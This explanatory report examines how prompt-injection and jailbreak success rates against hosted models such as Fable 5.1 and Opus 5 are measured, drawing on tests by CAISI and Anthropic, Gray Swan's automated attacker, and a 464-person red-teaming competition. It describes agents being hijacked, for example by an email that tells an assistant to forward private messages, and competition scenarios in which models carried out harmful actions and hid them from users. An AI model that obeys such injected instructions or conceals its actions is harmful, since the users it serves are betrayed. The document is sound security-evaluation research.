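In one of Anthropic's prompt-injection tests, Fable 5.1 worked in a web browser on 110 scenarios with 10 attempts each, without the usual safeguards against injection. A substitute model took over in 16% of attempts, and those attempts included 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in about 12% of attempts with a substitute and 0.9% of attempts without one, or 2.64% overall. The difference doesn't prove that the substitutes are easier to attack, because a filter decided which attempts they received.

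A filter that sends flagged requests to a substitute model can make the system comply with harmful requests more often. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its substitutes scored slightly worse on alignment than Fable 5.1 alone, because the substitutes, which are older models, answered some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused. The older models may be less able to give dangerous help, though. The system prompt in Anthropic's chat product improved the handling of harmful requests, so results from the API alone can differ from what users of the product see.

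A tester who doesn't record which model answered may attribute a jailbreak to the wrong model. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs.

Testers of general ability differ in how they count answers from a substitute model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of its tasks in place of Fable 5, and included those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the substitute answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Jailbreak studies could likewise report one ASR for the whole service and another for responses from the named model.

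### Official and company tests with repeated attempts

The largest official and company tests with repeated attempts mostly concern prompt injection. The user wants the harmful answer in a jailbreak but is usually the victim of a prompt injection, for example when an email contains instructions for an AI assistant to forward private messages. A model may resist one kind of attack and not the other, so the success rates in these tests are not estimates of jailbreak ASR, but they do show how repeated attempts affect measurements on hosted models.

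In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that attacks meant to make the assistant carry out five harmful tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

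New attacks raised the success rate more than repeated attempts did. In one simulated workplace, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model on some of the workplace's ordinary user tasks and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

Company tests of newer models also give results for several attempt counts. The table adds results for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and for Fable 5 and Opus 5 from the September 2026 system card. Its last column shows what the success rate over multiple attempts would be, given the one-attempt rate, if every case were equally hard and the attempts were independent.

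| Target model | One attempt | More attempts | If all cases were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | >99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38%, 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | >99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% after 10, 6.5% after 15 | 5.8%, 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% after 10, 4.8% after 15 | 3.9%, 5.8% |

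The measured rates are all lower than those in the last column, as expected when some cases are much harder than others. The rows use different attacks, so they don't show whether models became safer over time. Rates also vary greatly by setting, even for one model. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding test. In the computer-use test, the safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

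Results under the same benchmark name can also change. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates for Opus 5 of 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. In the September card, they are 0.4% and 4.8%. In between, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the test began to include substitute models. The published rates don't show how much each change contributed. Fable 5.1 did best on the new version, with 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15.

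#### Two hundred attempts per scenario

Anthropic also reports results from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each. Gray Swan trains Shade on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, so the test is demanding. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success, with reasoning on and the additional injection safeguards off.

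| | Older Shade, attempts | Older Shade, scenarios | Stronger Shade, attempts | Stronger Shade, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |

With the stronger attacker, 200 attempts were enough to succeed in nearly every scenario, so the scenario counts barely differ between models, although the success rates per attempt range from 19.5% to 90.9%. The scenario counts are more informative with the older attacker, because they show that all 200 attempts failed in nine scenarios, which can't be inferred from a success rate of 9.3% per attempt.

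The choice of attacker also reversed a ranking, since Opus 5 was harder to attack than Fable 5.1 with the older version of the attacker but easier with the stronger one. Much of the Fable 5.1 result reflects a third model, Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in the older test and about 64% in the newer one. No attack succeeded when Fable 5.1 itself answered, but the filter may have sent the more dangerous requests to Opus 4.8.

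### A competition with 464 participants

Public competitions let many people search for attacks at once. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyze one in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Gray Swan ran it over three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool. Excluding duplicates, the 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. This was also a test of prompt injection, and most scenarios required the model to carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user.

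The ASR here is the share of all attempts that succeeded, which ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini.

A small test could easily have found no successful attacks on Opus 4.5. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would all fail 61% of the time. Several models' success counts also began to climb faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found a good strategy and reused it.

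The most widely effective attack pattern worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, with only small changes of wording. One participant contributed all 63 examples of it. A smaller competition with 20 of the 464 participants, chosen at random, would have had a 4% chance of including that person.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attack set collected from weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable. Many attacks also failed when repeated on the model they had first worked on, as Best-of-N prompts often did.

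CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that competitions are valuable because people adapt to each target, while fixed tests go out of date. But the rates are hard to interpret because participants chose their own targets and scenarios, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the rates. The published 95% interval for tool-use scenarios, 4.68% to 4.96%, appears to treat every attempt as independent, so it is probably much too narrow.

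Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, information that real attackers usually lack.

### Realism and control

Testing a hosted service, unlike testing a local copy of the weights, includes the filters, substitute models and faults that users encounter, but it seldom shows what caused a result. If the ASR falls from 30% in May to 15% in June, the company may have changed the weights, the filter, the system prompt or a default setting, or the requests may have gone to different servers.

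Testers can still make some comparisons fairer. Alternating two attacks request by request exposes both to roughly the same conditions. If one runs on Monday and the other on Tuesday, a change in the service could be mistaken for a difference between the attacks. Repeating a fixed set of requests at the start and end of a study can reveal a large change in the service during that time. On OpenRouter, testers can also restrict requests to providers they choose.

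Anthropic could separate Fable 5.1's results from Opus 4.8's because it had records of which model answered each request. An outside tester can do the same only if the service returns that information with every response.
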